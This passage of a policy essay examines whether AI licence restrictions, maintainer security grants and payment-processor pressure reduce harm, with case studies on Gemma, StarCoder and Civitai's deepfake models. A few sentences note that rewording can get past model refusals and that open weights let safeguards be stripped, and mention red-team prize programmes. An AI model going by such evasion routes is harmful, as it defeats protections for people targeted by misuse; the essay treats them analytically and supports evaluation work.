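A licence that forbids harmful uses is more likely to deter a company with a lot to lose than a seller with little. Suppose a forbidden use would earn $50,000 and there is a 1% chance that the developer sues. A large company might lose $10 million in damages, legal fees and cancelled contracts, an expected loss of $100,000, so it would stay away. An anonymous seller with savings of $5,000 has an expected loss of $50 and would go ahead. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), an essay by a licensing lawyer, points out that a court can take only what the violator has, which may be nothing, and the developer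 still has to pay its lawyers. But the essay also argues that terms can be worth having even if they don't always work.

A licence is therefore more likely to deter established firms, which already face other laws and have reputations to protect, than anonymous abusers. It may also deter harmless uses, because a cautious company that can't tell whether a vague clause covers its product may choose a different model.

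### More models, but a smaller share

McDuff and colleagues measured adoption in 2024 and again in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The percentages are shares of licensed models on Hugging Face.

| Date | Share under RAIL licences | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1% | 209 |
| January 2023 | 10% | 4,035 |
| January 2024 | 24.0% | 41,700 |
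| 2025 | 12.1% | About 78,000 |

The last number is calculated from the 2025 study's total of almost 650,000 licensed models. The number of models under these licences grew, which fits McDuff and colleagues' description of growing adoption, but the share fell by half in little more than a year. The size of the fall is approximate because the two studies may have grouped some licences differently. Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT covered 61.5% in 2025.

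The rapid growth before 2024 is weaker evidence of developers' concern than it looks. The most common purpose of models with RAIL licences was generating images from text, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions, so its developers' choice of licence probably accounts for thousands of these models. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads in 2024, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

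Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a model card that referred to a use policy. This figure includes Llama and Gemma models, so it isn't comparable with the 12.1%. Another 19.2% were Qwen models, nearly all under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Even if they did, the policy might have little legal force, because it would take away some of the broad rights that Apache 2.0 grants to use a model, and the licence already sets the conditions for redistributing it.

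Several developers have dropped their restrictions. DeepSeek restricted how its V3 model could be used but released R1 under the MIT licence. Ai2 removed the restrictions from Dolma, a collection of training data, which allowed it to release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion moved to an open-source licence and then back to a restrictive one.

Google made the same change on 2 April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announcement says that developers can now build without having "to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Older Gemma models remain under the earlier terms.

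Google's explanation is promotional, but it suggests that some developers had read the restrictions and found them a nuisance. If everyone had ignored them, dropping them would have attracted few new users. The explanation doesn't show whether the old terms had deterred harmful users or only careful ones. Researchers could investigate this by comparing what people build on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. For example, the old terms forbid sexual chatbots. If these made up a much larger share of Gemma 4's derivatives than of Gemma 3's, and the two models were otherwise equally suitable, that would suggest the ban had some effect.

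### How the terms disappear downstream

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of original models with those of their derivatives. The licences differed in 15% of 320,065 pairs. They mostly changed from restrictive licences to permissive ones or ones that require derivatives to stay open. The Gemma licence, for example, most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms require derivatives to keep its restrictions.

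The other 85% kept the same licence, but many of the original models already had permissive licences, so there were no restrictions to remove. The share of restricted models whose derivatives kept the restrictions would be a better measure of how often developers respect them.

Applications omit the terms much more often. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence data on 1.6 million models and then searched GitHub for programs that used the more popular ones. They found about 7,000 of these models used in more than 136,000 projects. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% had conflicting licences, usually because the project had a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictions. Among projects using a model with an AI-specific licence, such as a RAIL or Llama licence, only 0.4% kept that type of licence.

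This 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads AI licences. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in 3.2% of links when they applied the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, and in 1.1% when they applied rules from an earlier study. Neither set of rules accounts for restrictions on use. About 30 of the 35.5 percentage points come from cases in which a permissive licence replaced an AI-specific one.

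A follow-up audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and about 78% of those steps ended with a permissive licence.

StarCoder, a model that writes code, shows how this happens. The BigCode research project published it under a RAIL licence. A programmer can write a tool that loads StarCoder, put the tool on GitHub and label it MIT, the usual choice for small projects. A company that finds the tool may read only the MIT label and conclude that it can use the tool for anything. Jewitt and colleagues identified 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, and 314 of them did not carry StarCoder's licence forward.

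Large developers can cause similar confusion. DeepSeek trained smaller models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama, to imitate R1. Chae and colleagues point out that both the MIT licence and the original model's terms apply to the resulting models. Someone who notices only the MIT licence could miss Meta's restrictions.

### Does a missing label mean harmful use?

The audits measured whether documents and labels survived, not how people behaved. A person can leave out the licence and use StarCoder only to write accounting software, or copy the whole licence into a project and then violate it.

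Some of the projects may not have broken the duty to pass on the terms. Jewitt and colleagues searched for Python code that loads a model. Such code often contains only the model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The programmer has shared a tool but arguably hasn't distributed the model, and the user can read the original licence on the model's page. A programmer who includes the weights, or runs the model as an online service, has a much clearer duty under terms like Gemma's.

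Programmers are careless with other licences too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. These licences require very little, yet 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. Even when a model had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice.

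That is close to the 4.2% survival rate for AI-specific licences, though the two studies measured different things. Programmers who lose a two-line copyright notice probably aren't trying to evade it, so the loss of use restrictions looks more like general neglect than a rejection of limits on harm. Better tools could help, since Jewitt and colleagues calculated in 2025 that choosing a different licence for the application would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts.

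The missing terms still matter because the law-abiding companies that a licence is most likely to influence may adopt a tool without learning that the licence exists, and so can't follow its restrictions. The omission probably has little effect on someone who already intends to cause harm.

Nobody has published a direct test, which would compare how often people misuse similar models with and without restrictions. McDuff and colleagues report that tools for checking whether people follow the terms are "severely lacking". Existing software can detect which model a program uses, but not whether someone is using it to deceive voters. It is also unknown how many would-be abusers moved to a less restricted model, as Partnership on AI feared they would.

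### Could a developer win in court?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce most of these terms. An open-source software licence gets much of its force from copyright. Copying the code would be illegal without the licence, so the owner can attach conditions to permission. But copyright protects works by human authors, and an automated process produces a model's weights. Even if a court accepted the engineers as authors, it might decide that the weights are purely functional, like a procedure, and so not covered by copyright.

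The developer could still sue for breach of contract but, as with reseller fees, that is difficult if the user got the model from someone else. Chae and colleagues also note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Federal copyright law may also override the contract. Some courts won't enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright doesn't protect, while others might, so the result could depend on where the case is heard.

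By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over terms of this kind, although there were obvious cases to bring. The Stable Diffusion licences contain terms that would prohibit fake sexual images of real people, and many people have used the model to make them. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a model developer, sued websites for using open models in this way. Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting leaked copies of its first LLaMA model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

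Developers of closed models can enforce their terms without going to court. When a group supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot imitating him, OpenAI banned the account of the chatbot's developer. Developers of open-weight models have no user accounts to close, but their licence terms can still give a hosting site a reason to remove a model. A large firm's lawyers may also advise against a forbidden use, even if they expect the firm would win in court.

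Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law binds people who never accepted a licence, and a public prosecutor can enforce it even when the developer has no interest in doing so. Lawmakers can also require developers to include certain terms in their licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of some systems that generate images, video or audio to include hidden labels showing that AI made the content. A developer that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the labelling feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Under an ordinary use-restriction licence, the developer has no legal duty to act.

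### The open-source objection

A licence that forbids harmful uses can't count as open source, because the Open Source Initiative doesn't allow licences to forbid use in a particular field. Defenders of open source fear that without this rule, developers would each ban the uses they dislike, and nobody could safely combine their work.

The restrictions can also block good uses. One early Stable Diffusion licence prohibits using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. This ban might prevent a dangerous amateur diagnosis, but it would also stop a hospital from using its own version that it had trained and carefully tested. A law can allow the hospital's use and forbid the amateur's, but a short list of restrictions written for every possible user usually can't.

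Supporters have several replies. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that these licences serve the public interest by prohibiting harmful applications and encouraging responsible use. The Open Source Initiative's essay *On the emerging landscape of open AI* suggests treating responsible licensing as a "flavor of open", while acknowledging the argument that use restrictions don't work. The software company Sonar proposes asking whether real people are working together on a project, a test that Stable Diffusion and BLOOM had already passed. The AI Act's open-source exemption is also more flexible than the Open Source Initiative, since it allows proportionate safety restrictions.

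Most of these replies concern what people should call "open". A stronger reply is that a restricted release gives users more freedom if the developer would otherwise keep the model closed. BLOOM's developers appear to have been in this position, since they said they could not accept an ordinary open-source licence. The argument is much weaker for Google, DeepSeek and Ai2, which all later published comparable work without the restrictions.

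## Paying maintainers for security work

Volunteer maintainers fix security flaws, but most of the benefit goes to the people who use their software. Suppose a fix takes 30 hours and the maintainer values their time at $50 an hour. The fix takes $1,500 worth of time but may be worth only $200 to the maintainer. If 10,000 companies use the software and the fix saves each of them $5, it is worth $50,000 to them in total. But no company would pay $1,500 to save $5, so unless someone collects money from many users, the maintainer works at a loss.

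This problem became widely known in December 2021, when a flaw in Log4j, a free program for keeping activity logs, exposed a large share of the world's servers to attack. According to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*, an average cloud system includes more than 500 outside components, and unpaid volunteers maintain many of them. Their work is growing because AI makes flaws much easier to find. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* projects about 100,000 CVEs, the public records of individual software flaws, in 2026. By late October, the count was 125% higher than a year before.

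### Donations, bounties and grants

A donation does not oblige a maintainer to do any particular work. GitHub Sponsors, which began in 2019, lets anyone give money to a developer, and donors have given more than $100 million, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) counts more than 49,000 users who can receive donations, so an equal split would give each about $2,000 for the whole period. Half of the maintainers surveyed in *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) said that sponsorship motivated them fully or a great deal, but only 20.7% were satisfied with the amount.

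A bounty pays for a specific task, usually finding a flaw. The money goes to the finder, while the maintainers must check the report and write the fix. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a careless AI-written report has a 1% chance of winning it. Sending the report earns $10 on average, which makes it worthwhile if it takes two minutes. If the maintainers need an hour to check each such report, they spend an average of 100 hours for every real flaw.

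The maintainers of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, closed their bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because they were getting so many worthless reports. Three days later, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, thought that this "may not make much difference", according to LWN. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI-written reports became common (*High-Quality Chaos* (2026)). People evidently report flaws without a reward, but it is less clear that ending the reward improved the reports, because AI tools also got better and curl moved its reporting to a different site in March.

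A grant can pay maintainers themselves and require them to do something in return. The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund is the best-documented example.

### How GitHub's fund works

GitHub launched its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024 with $1.25 million from companies and foundations, including Microsoft, Stripe and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Any maintainer of a project with a valid open-source licence can apply if they live where GitHub Sponsors operates. GitHub also seeks out projects. It approached evcc, a program that manages electric car charging, which then applied and went before a selection committee (evcc's *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund*).

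The maintainers train for three weeks. At launch, GitHub asked for 5 to 10 hours a week and said each project would agree on its own security goals with the fund's experts. The evcc project describes about 20 video sessions, with tasks in between. Its maintainers wrote a plan for responding to attacks, restricted what their automated build tools could do, and learned to use software that searches code for flaws.

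Each project receives $10,000. In the fourth session, each got $6,000 during the training and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months (GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*). The delayed payments give maintainers a reason to keep working on security after the training ends, if GitHub is willing to withhold them. GitHub mentions no project that lost a payment in its reports on the four sessions.

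| | Sessions 1 and 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2025 | September 2025 | From April 2026 |
| Projects | 71 | 67 | 50 |
| Money | $710,000 | $670,000 | Over $500,000 |
| Main reported result | Over 1,100 vulnerabilities fixed; 80% of projects turned on three or more GitHub security features | 99% of projects finished with core GitHub security features turned on | Maintainers' accounts of what they changed |

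The session 3 figures come from GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*. The measures change from one session to the next, so the table can't show whether the fund is becoming more effective.

The 1,100 fixes are the strongest result because they are changes to the code itself. They average about 15 per project and $645 each, which is cheap if the flaws were serious. But they were detected by CodeQL, GitHub's automatic scanner, and scanners flag minor problems and false alarms as well as dangerous flaws. A project's first scan also finds a backlog of old problems, so the project won't have as many to fix every year.

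The 99% figure is weaker evidence of what maintainers do in practice, because a maintainer can turn on a feature in minutes and then ignore its warnings. CVE counts are also ambiguous. Participants had issued 191 by the end of the third session, which could mean that they found more flaws, disclosed them more honestly, or had more to begin with.

### Would these projects have improved anyway?

Maintainers who apply for security training probably care about security already. Bellini (2026) says in *What I learned securing Sniffnet with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* that Sniffnet, a network monitor, had always had a "security-first mindset". GitHub invited OpenClaw, an AI agent project, to the fund partly because OpenClaw's maintainers wanted better security. These projects might have made some of the same changes without the fund, especially since the EU's new security rules gave many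 of them another reason to make them.

It is also hard to tell how much the money contributed, because participants got training, access to experts, a group of peers and a deadline along with the $10,000. The security features were already free to more than 280,000 maintainers, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, so nobody needed a grant to turn them on. GitHub concluded that the three-week limit mattered more than the money. Similarly, in an earlier survey about new security standards, more maintainers wanted help understanding the standards (54%) than payment for the work (47%), according to Help Net Security's *Unpaid open source maintainers struggle with increased security demands*.

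A lottery could separate these effects. GitHub's committee would choose 200 suitable applicants and randomly assign them to four groups of 50, which would get the money, the training, both, or neither. The group that got neither could join a later session. A year later, outside researchers would check what share of each group's projects had fixed every serious flaw within 30 days of a report. They would have to look for flaws the same way in all 200 projects, because otherwise a project that scans its own code would look worse than one that doesn't.

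Invented results might look like this:

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| **No money** | 40% | 60% |
| **$10,000** | 45% | 70% |

Training adds 20 points without the money and 25 with it, while the money adds 5 points, or 10 with training. With 200 projects, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points between the half that got the money and the half that didn't. The lottery would probably detect the effect of training but miss the effect of the money. GitHub's four sessions included 188 projects in total, so measuring the money's separate effect would take a much larger programme.

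Researchers could run a weaker test now, without GitHub's help, by comparing the first participants with projects that joined in 2026, using the later group's public code from 2025. Both groups chose to take part, so their maintainers are probably similarly motivated. The projects may differ in other ways, though, because GitHub set out to recruit less visible components after the second session.

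None of these comparisons would reveal displacement. An attacker who finds one component well defended can try the other 499 in the same system.

### What AI companies gain from a $12.5 million grant

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in funding from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security programmes manage the money: Alpha-Omega, which makes grants, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

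The donors depend on the software they are paying to protect. AWS, which gave $2.5 million, says that secure open-source projects are the foundation of its cloud services. Because the companies split the cost, each benefits from the whole programme while paying for only part of it.

AI companies have also added to the maintainers' work. According to AWS, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source projects, which maintainers then have to fix. The grant pays for part of that work, but it also promotes the donors' products. The AWS announcement spends several paragraphs on Amazon's AI services, and each project in GitHub's fund gets GitHub's AI coding assistant and $100,000 of credit on Microsoft's cloud. The credit has ten times the face value of the cash, but it costs Microsoft less than that amount and may turn a project into a long-term customer. The tools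 can still help maintainers, but the donors' interests may influence what kind of help they get.

Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* aims to help at least 10,000 important projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers have wide access to them. Even if the whole $12.5 million went to this goal, each project would get at most $1,250 on average, an eighth of GitHub's grant. Most projects will therefore get tools and guidance instead of money.

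Alpha-Omega has usually made larger grants to fewer recipients. In 2025, it spent more than $3.5 million on security engineers at major open-source foundations and $1.25 million on over 60 audits, about $20,000 each. One current grant pays for a part-time team to work with the volunteers who protect Drupal, a program for building websites. Alpha-Omega reports that the programme published 256 security advisories in five months. After six weeks, the Drupal Association reported that AI could produce findings faster than volunteers could check them (The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative*).

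Paying people to check reports may therefore do more good than paying people to find flaws. In the community member's decision rule, paying for checks lowers *T*, the time a practice takes, instead of raising *W*, the reward. GitHub and Microsoft tried this approach in a pilot for six projects, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending them to the maintainers (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

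### Do paid maintainers do more security work?

Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of businesses, surveyed 400 of them in 2024. It found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* gives figures for some of these practices:

| Practice | Paid | Unpaid |
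|---|---|---|
| Two-factor authentication | 76% | 68% |
| Automatic code analysis | 75% | 59% |
| Fixes and advice for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% |

Paid maintainers were only 12% to 30% more likely to do the work on these three practices, so the headline figure must come from larger gaps on other practices. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in the result. Businesses tend to pay for widely used projects, whose maintainers have good reasons to take security seriously even without pay.

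The work paid developers do depends on what the payer wants. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) compared developers who contribute to the programming language Rust. Paid developers focused more on new features than volunteers did, and being paid made a developer more likely to become a long-term contributor. A company that hires a developer to add a feature may get no security work.

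Money also may not give a volunteer more time. Depierre (2026) complains in *The Hobbyist Maintainer Economic Gravity Well* that almost nobody has asked whether payment would help hobbyists. A person with a full-time job can't easily cut their hours for a single $10,000 grant. That may be why GitHub's short programme suited its participants, several of whom said a longer one would have been too much. A salary, like those Alpha-Omega funds, better suits a project that needs attention every week.

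### Does payment weaken the wish to volunteer?

Crowding out happens when a reward makes people less willing to do something they used to do for its own sake. Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, looked for it among about 10,000 developers who had signed up to receive donations through GitHub Sponsors. After the scheme began, these developers started 54% more projects than similar developers who never signed up. But after developers received their first donation, the number of projects they started fell by 16% compared with developers still waiting for one. Those who had received a donation also opened fewer issues (public notes about bugs and other problems), but changed their code as often as before.

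The 54% figure probably overstates the scheme's effect. Conti and colleagues didn't know when each developer had signed up, so they counted everyone who joined by June 2022 as affected from May 2019, when the scheme launched. A developer whose work took off in 2021 and who then signed up would look like someone responding to the launch.

The 16% drop is consistent with crowding out, but also with developers turning to maintaining existing projects because people now pay for them. If small donations had disappointed developers, their activity should have fallen further when GitHub stopped matching the money, but it didn't. Medappa, Tunc and Li found in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* that sponsored developers did more maintenance, such as reviewing other people's changes, and contributed as much new code as before. But they asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow,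 a help site for programmers.

A shift from new projects to maintenance is mostly good for security. The drop in issues is more worrying, because fewer people may be reporting faults. But neither study measured security fixes, and both looked at donations without conditions. A grant with deadlines and check-ins could feel more like a job, which might weaken a volunteer's motivation more than a donation would, or might get the work done.

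### Paying for safer models

These grants already pay for security work on some of the software that runs open models. GitHub's fund has supported Ollama, which lets people run models on their own computers, and Alpha-Omega paid for an audit of vLLM, which many companies use to serve models to customers. This work can stop attackers from breaking into computers that run the software, but it doesn't stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon.

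Paying for safer model behaviour is harder because a funder can't easily verify the result. After a programmer repairs a software flaw, a tester can repeat the attack and see that it fails. But a model that refuses a dangerous request may agree when someone words it differently. Even if a model refuses 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests, it could still answer about 1% of such requests. Attackers would look for the wording that works or, with open weights, remove the safeguards.

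Paying people to find dangerous behaviour is easier, because a judge can check a finding by repeating the request that caused it. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new ways to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b misbehave. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages, pays researchers to test for dangerous abilities. Its recipients include SecureBio, which studies whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Neither scheme gives volunteers who publish derivative models a reason to make those models safer.

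A grant for that volunteer could cover testing before release, including attempts to remove the safeguards. The funder could hold back part of the money until an independent tester had tried the model with requests kept secret from the volunteer. The grant would also have to make up for lost users, a problem maintainers rarely face when they fix a security flaw. For an uploader whose followers want a model without safeguards, that loss could be larger than any grant a funder would consider.

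## Pressure from payment companies and hosting sites

An uploader whose followers want a model without safeguards may turn down any grant, but still needs a site to host the model. The site needs a way to charge its users. A payment company can therefore change what thousands of uploaders do by threatening to stop serving one site.

### How losing a service differs from missing a reward

A site that loses its card payments may go out of business, whereas someone who turns down a reward is no worse off than before. The community member's decision rule also applies to sites, and such a loss makes the penalty, *F*, very large. *F* is smaller if the site can easily replace the service.

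Suppose a host earns $10 million a year, including $8 million through card payments and $1 million from models of real people. A $200,000 discount on card fees wouldn't persuade the host to remove those models. But suppose the payment company threatens to leave, and the host could recover only half of its card revenue by other means. The host would lose $4 million if the payment company left, so it should remove the models if it thinks the chance of that is more than 25%. If it could recover 95% of the card revenue, it would lose only $400,000 and could ignore the threat.

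The payment company risks much less. At a 3% fee, it would earn $240,000 a year from this host, and a scandal or lawsuit could easily cost it more.

Pressuring uploaders directly would have achieved little at Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that 2,804 people had uploaded models labelled as depicting celebrities. These models had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model, so the uploaders evidently weren't motivated by tips. But Civitai needed card payments, and any rule it made applied to all 2,804 uploaders.

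Other services are concentrated in a few firms too. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study of 38 sites dedicated to fake sexual images of people who had not consented. Cloudflare was the hosting provider the researchers identified most often, Google was the most common source of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail was the most common email provider. Each of these firms could put pressure on many such sites, but the sites were still using their services in early 2026.

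### Civitai's models of real people

By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Most were small add-ons that let an existing image model generate pictures of one person, and some could be made from only 20 photographs of that person. Hawkins and colleagues also checked a sample of 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96% depicted women. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one woman had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

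Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people on the site, but not models that could produce them. An uploader could advertise a model with innocent pictures, and anyone who downloaded it could make sexual ones in private.

The first major rule changes came on 23 April 2025. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content under pressure from payment companies. It also stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

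These changes did not satisfy the company that handled Civitai's card payments. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) announced on 20 May that card payments would stop that Friday. The payment company then left a day early, without warning. Civitai urged users to buy annual memberships while they could, and planned to accept cryptocurrency within days and American bank transfers a week later. It said it had enough money to continue for months. It refused to reverse the April changes because other payment companies would not begin talks without them.

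On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban even to innocent pictures, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford.

Civitai resumed card payments in October, when it turned Civitai Green, its version without explicit content, into a separate site with its own currency (Civitai, 2025). The main site continued to allow explicit content. Civitai therefore responded to the payment companies both by removing some material and by keeping other material off the site that took cards.

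Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic content and depictions of real celebrities in July 2025, calling the restrictions temporary. It also disabled a feature that let people import their models from Civitai, and told users that this feature had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai's content depicting real people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported the changes and quoted the announcement.

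### Payment companies, journalists and new laws

Civitai called its ban on content depicting real people "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. Journalists at 404 Media had also been reporting on abuse of the site since 2023.

Pressure from payment companies best explains how quickly Civitai acted and how much it removed. Civitai had to finish the removal within a week to prepare for a new payment service. The Take It Down Act concerns intimate images published without consent, so it can't explain a ban on fan art of Indiana Jones. Tensor.Art likewise blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations".

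Earlier pressure had achieved much less. OctoML, the company whose computers ran Civitai's image generator, began blocking some requests in December 2023 after an investigation by 404 Media. Civitai looked for a supplier that would not block them and soon announced that it had found a candidate. OctoML had less influence over Civitai than a card processor would because it was easier to replace.

Civitai's own rules also had a limited effect when no payment company was insisting on them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 "bounties", requests in which users offer money for a model or image, from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024, but they continued. An earlier safeguard, a notice that only non-sexual images of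 the person were allowed, was missing from 42% of the requests for explicit depictions.

Some of the banned requests were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper, published in January 2026, but these may have been old pages that nobody had deleted. The data end before Civitai lost its card payments, so they can't show whether people kept making new requests afterwards.

The causes are hard to separate completely, because payment companies also respond to news coverage and the prospect of new laws. Journalists may have influenced Civitai more by alarming its payment company than by embarrassing Civitai itself.

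### Where the deleted models went

Civitai users had begun saving models before the ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, often under names such as "Test model". A separate website listed which model each file contained. Researchers at the University of Zurich had counted at least 50,000 deletions from Civitai, so users had restored about a tenth of the models by then. People probably saved the most popular models first, so that tenth could account for a much larger share of downloads.

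Hugging Face had hosted few such models before. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 there in December 2024, though they looked only at versions of two popular image models and left out rarely used versions.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about what it would do. Its policy was open to interpretation. 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people, while Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) concludes that Hugging Face hosted models that broke its policy on sexual content.

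Many archived files were still on Hugging Face in 2026. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts for image models openly advertised for a use that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. One of the eight is an archive that links to files stored elsewhere and has no published content rules. Its links led to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by just 424 accounts. Reviewing 424 accounts would be a small job for a site with 13 million users. But 80% of the collections containing these files had a missing or empty description, and Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad content. Some of the files may also have been within its rules, which allow many kinds of sexual content.

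Two studies give very different figures for how many archived models had been deleted from their original host. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the harmful models in the archive were no longer on Civitai, where they first appeared. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people request fake sexual images. Nearly all the sexual models that users linked to were in a single archive, and the original host had deleted 63% of those at least once.

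The studies looked at different models. About 60% of the sexual models in the 4chan study depicted a specific person, the type Civitai had banned, compared with 4% of the models in Wang and colleagues' data. People also have more reason to link to an archive when the original is gone. The 63% therefore better reflects what people who want these images can still get, while the 12% better reflects the archive as a whole.

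Wang and colleagues also report a mass movement of models from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after the first rule changes. They suggest the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of site. But the archive gets all its models by copying them from other sites, so the movement could be a single bulk import.

The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on depicting real people, which came late in May and covered only a small part of what Wang and colleagues counted.

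### What would show a net fall in harm?

A model that survives in an archive may still do less harm than before. Casual users can't find it by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name, and the person who made it loses Civitai's audience, so has less reason to make another. Nobody has published a count of new celebrity models across all hosts, but a large drop would be good evidence that the ban worked, since people uploaded almost 2,400 to Civitai in December 2024 alone.

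Researchers could also follow the deleted models. The Zurich researchers have a list of them with each file's hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file, so identical copies have the same hash. Someone could use the list to find exact copies on other hosts and add up their downloads. The count should include substitutes as well, as in this invented example:

| Downloads per month | Before the ban | After the ban |
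|---|---|---|
| Banned models on Civitai | 500,000 | 0 |
| Copies on other hosts | 0 | 150,000 |
| Models that can undress anyone | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 400,000 |

Civitai's own records would show a fall of 500,000, but the real fall would be 200,000. Researchers could check whether the ban caused the fall by comparing these figures with downloads of models of fictional characters, which the ban did not cover.

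Substitutes are a serious concern because abusers no longer need a model of a particular person. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the fake sexual images and videos on the 4chan board depicted people who were not celebrities, and that a single photograph could be enough to make one. Earlier studies put the share at 4.7%, but they covered places that focused on celebrities, so the change is probably smaller than it looks. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, and seven would undress a woman when asked in plain words. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that moderation of any kind was rare, at 3%.

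Download counts also miss images that people make with online tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that in January 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. The total number of such images could have risen that month even if Civitai's ban was working well. Regular surveys that ask people whether someone has made such an image of them would cover every tool, though many victims never find out.

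### A rule that is cheap to follow and easy to check

GitHub used the threat of losing a service for a much simpler purpose, which was to get people who contribute code to use two-factor login. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Without it, an attacker who steals a maintainer's password could slip harmful code into software that thousands of companies use.

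When GitHub announced in May 2022 that it would require two-factor login, only 16.5% of its active users had already turned it on, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022). From March 2023, GitHub notified contributors in groups and gave each group 45 days to comply or risk losing access to the site (GitHub's *About mandatory two-factor authentication*).

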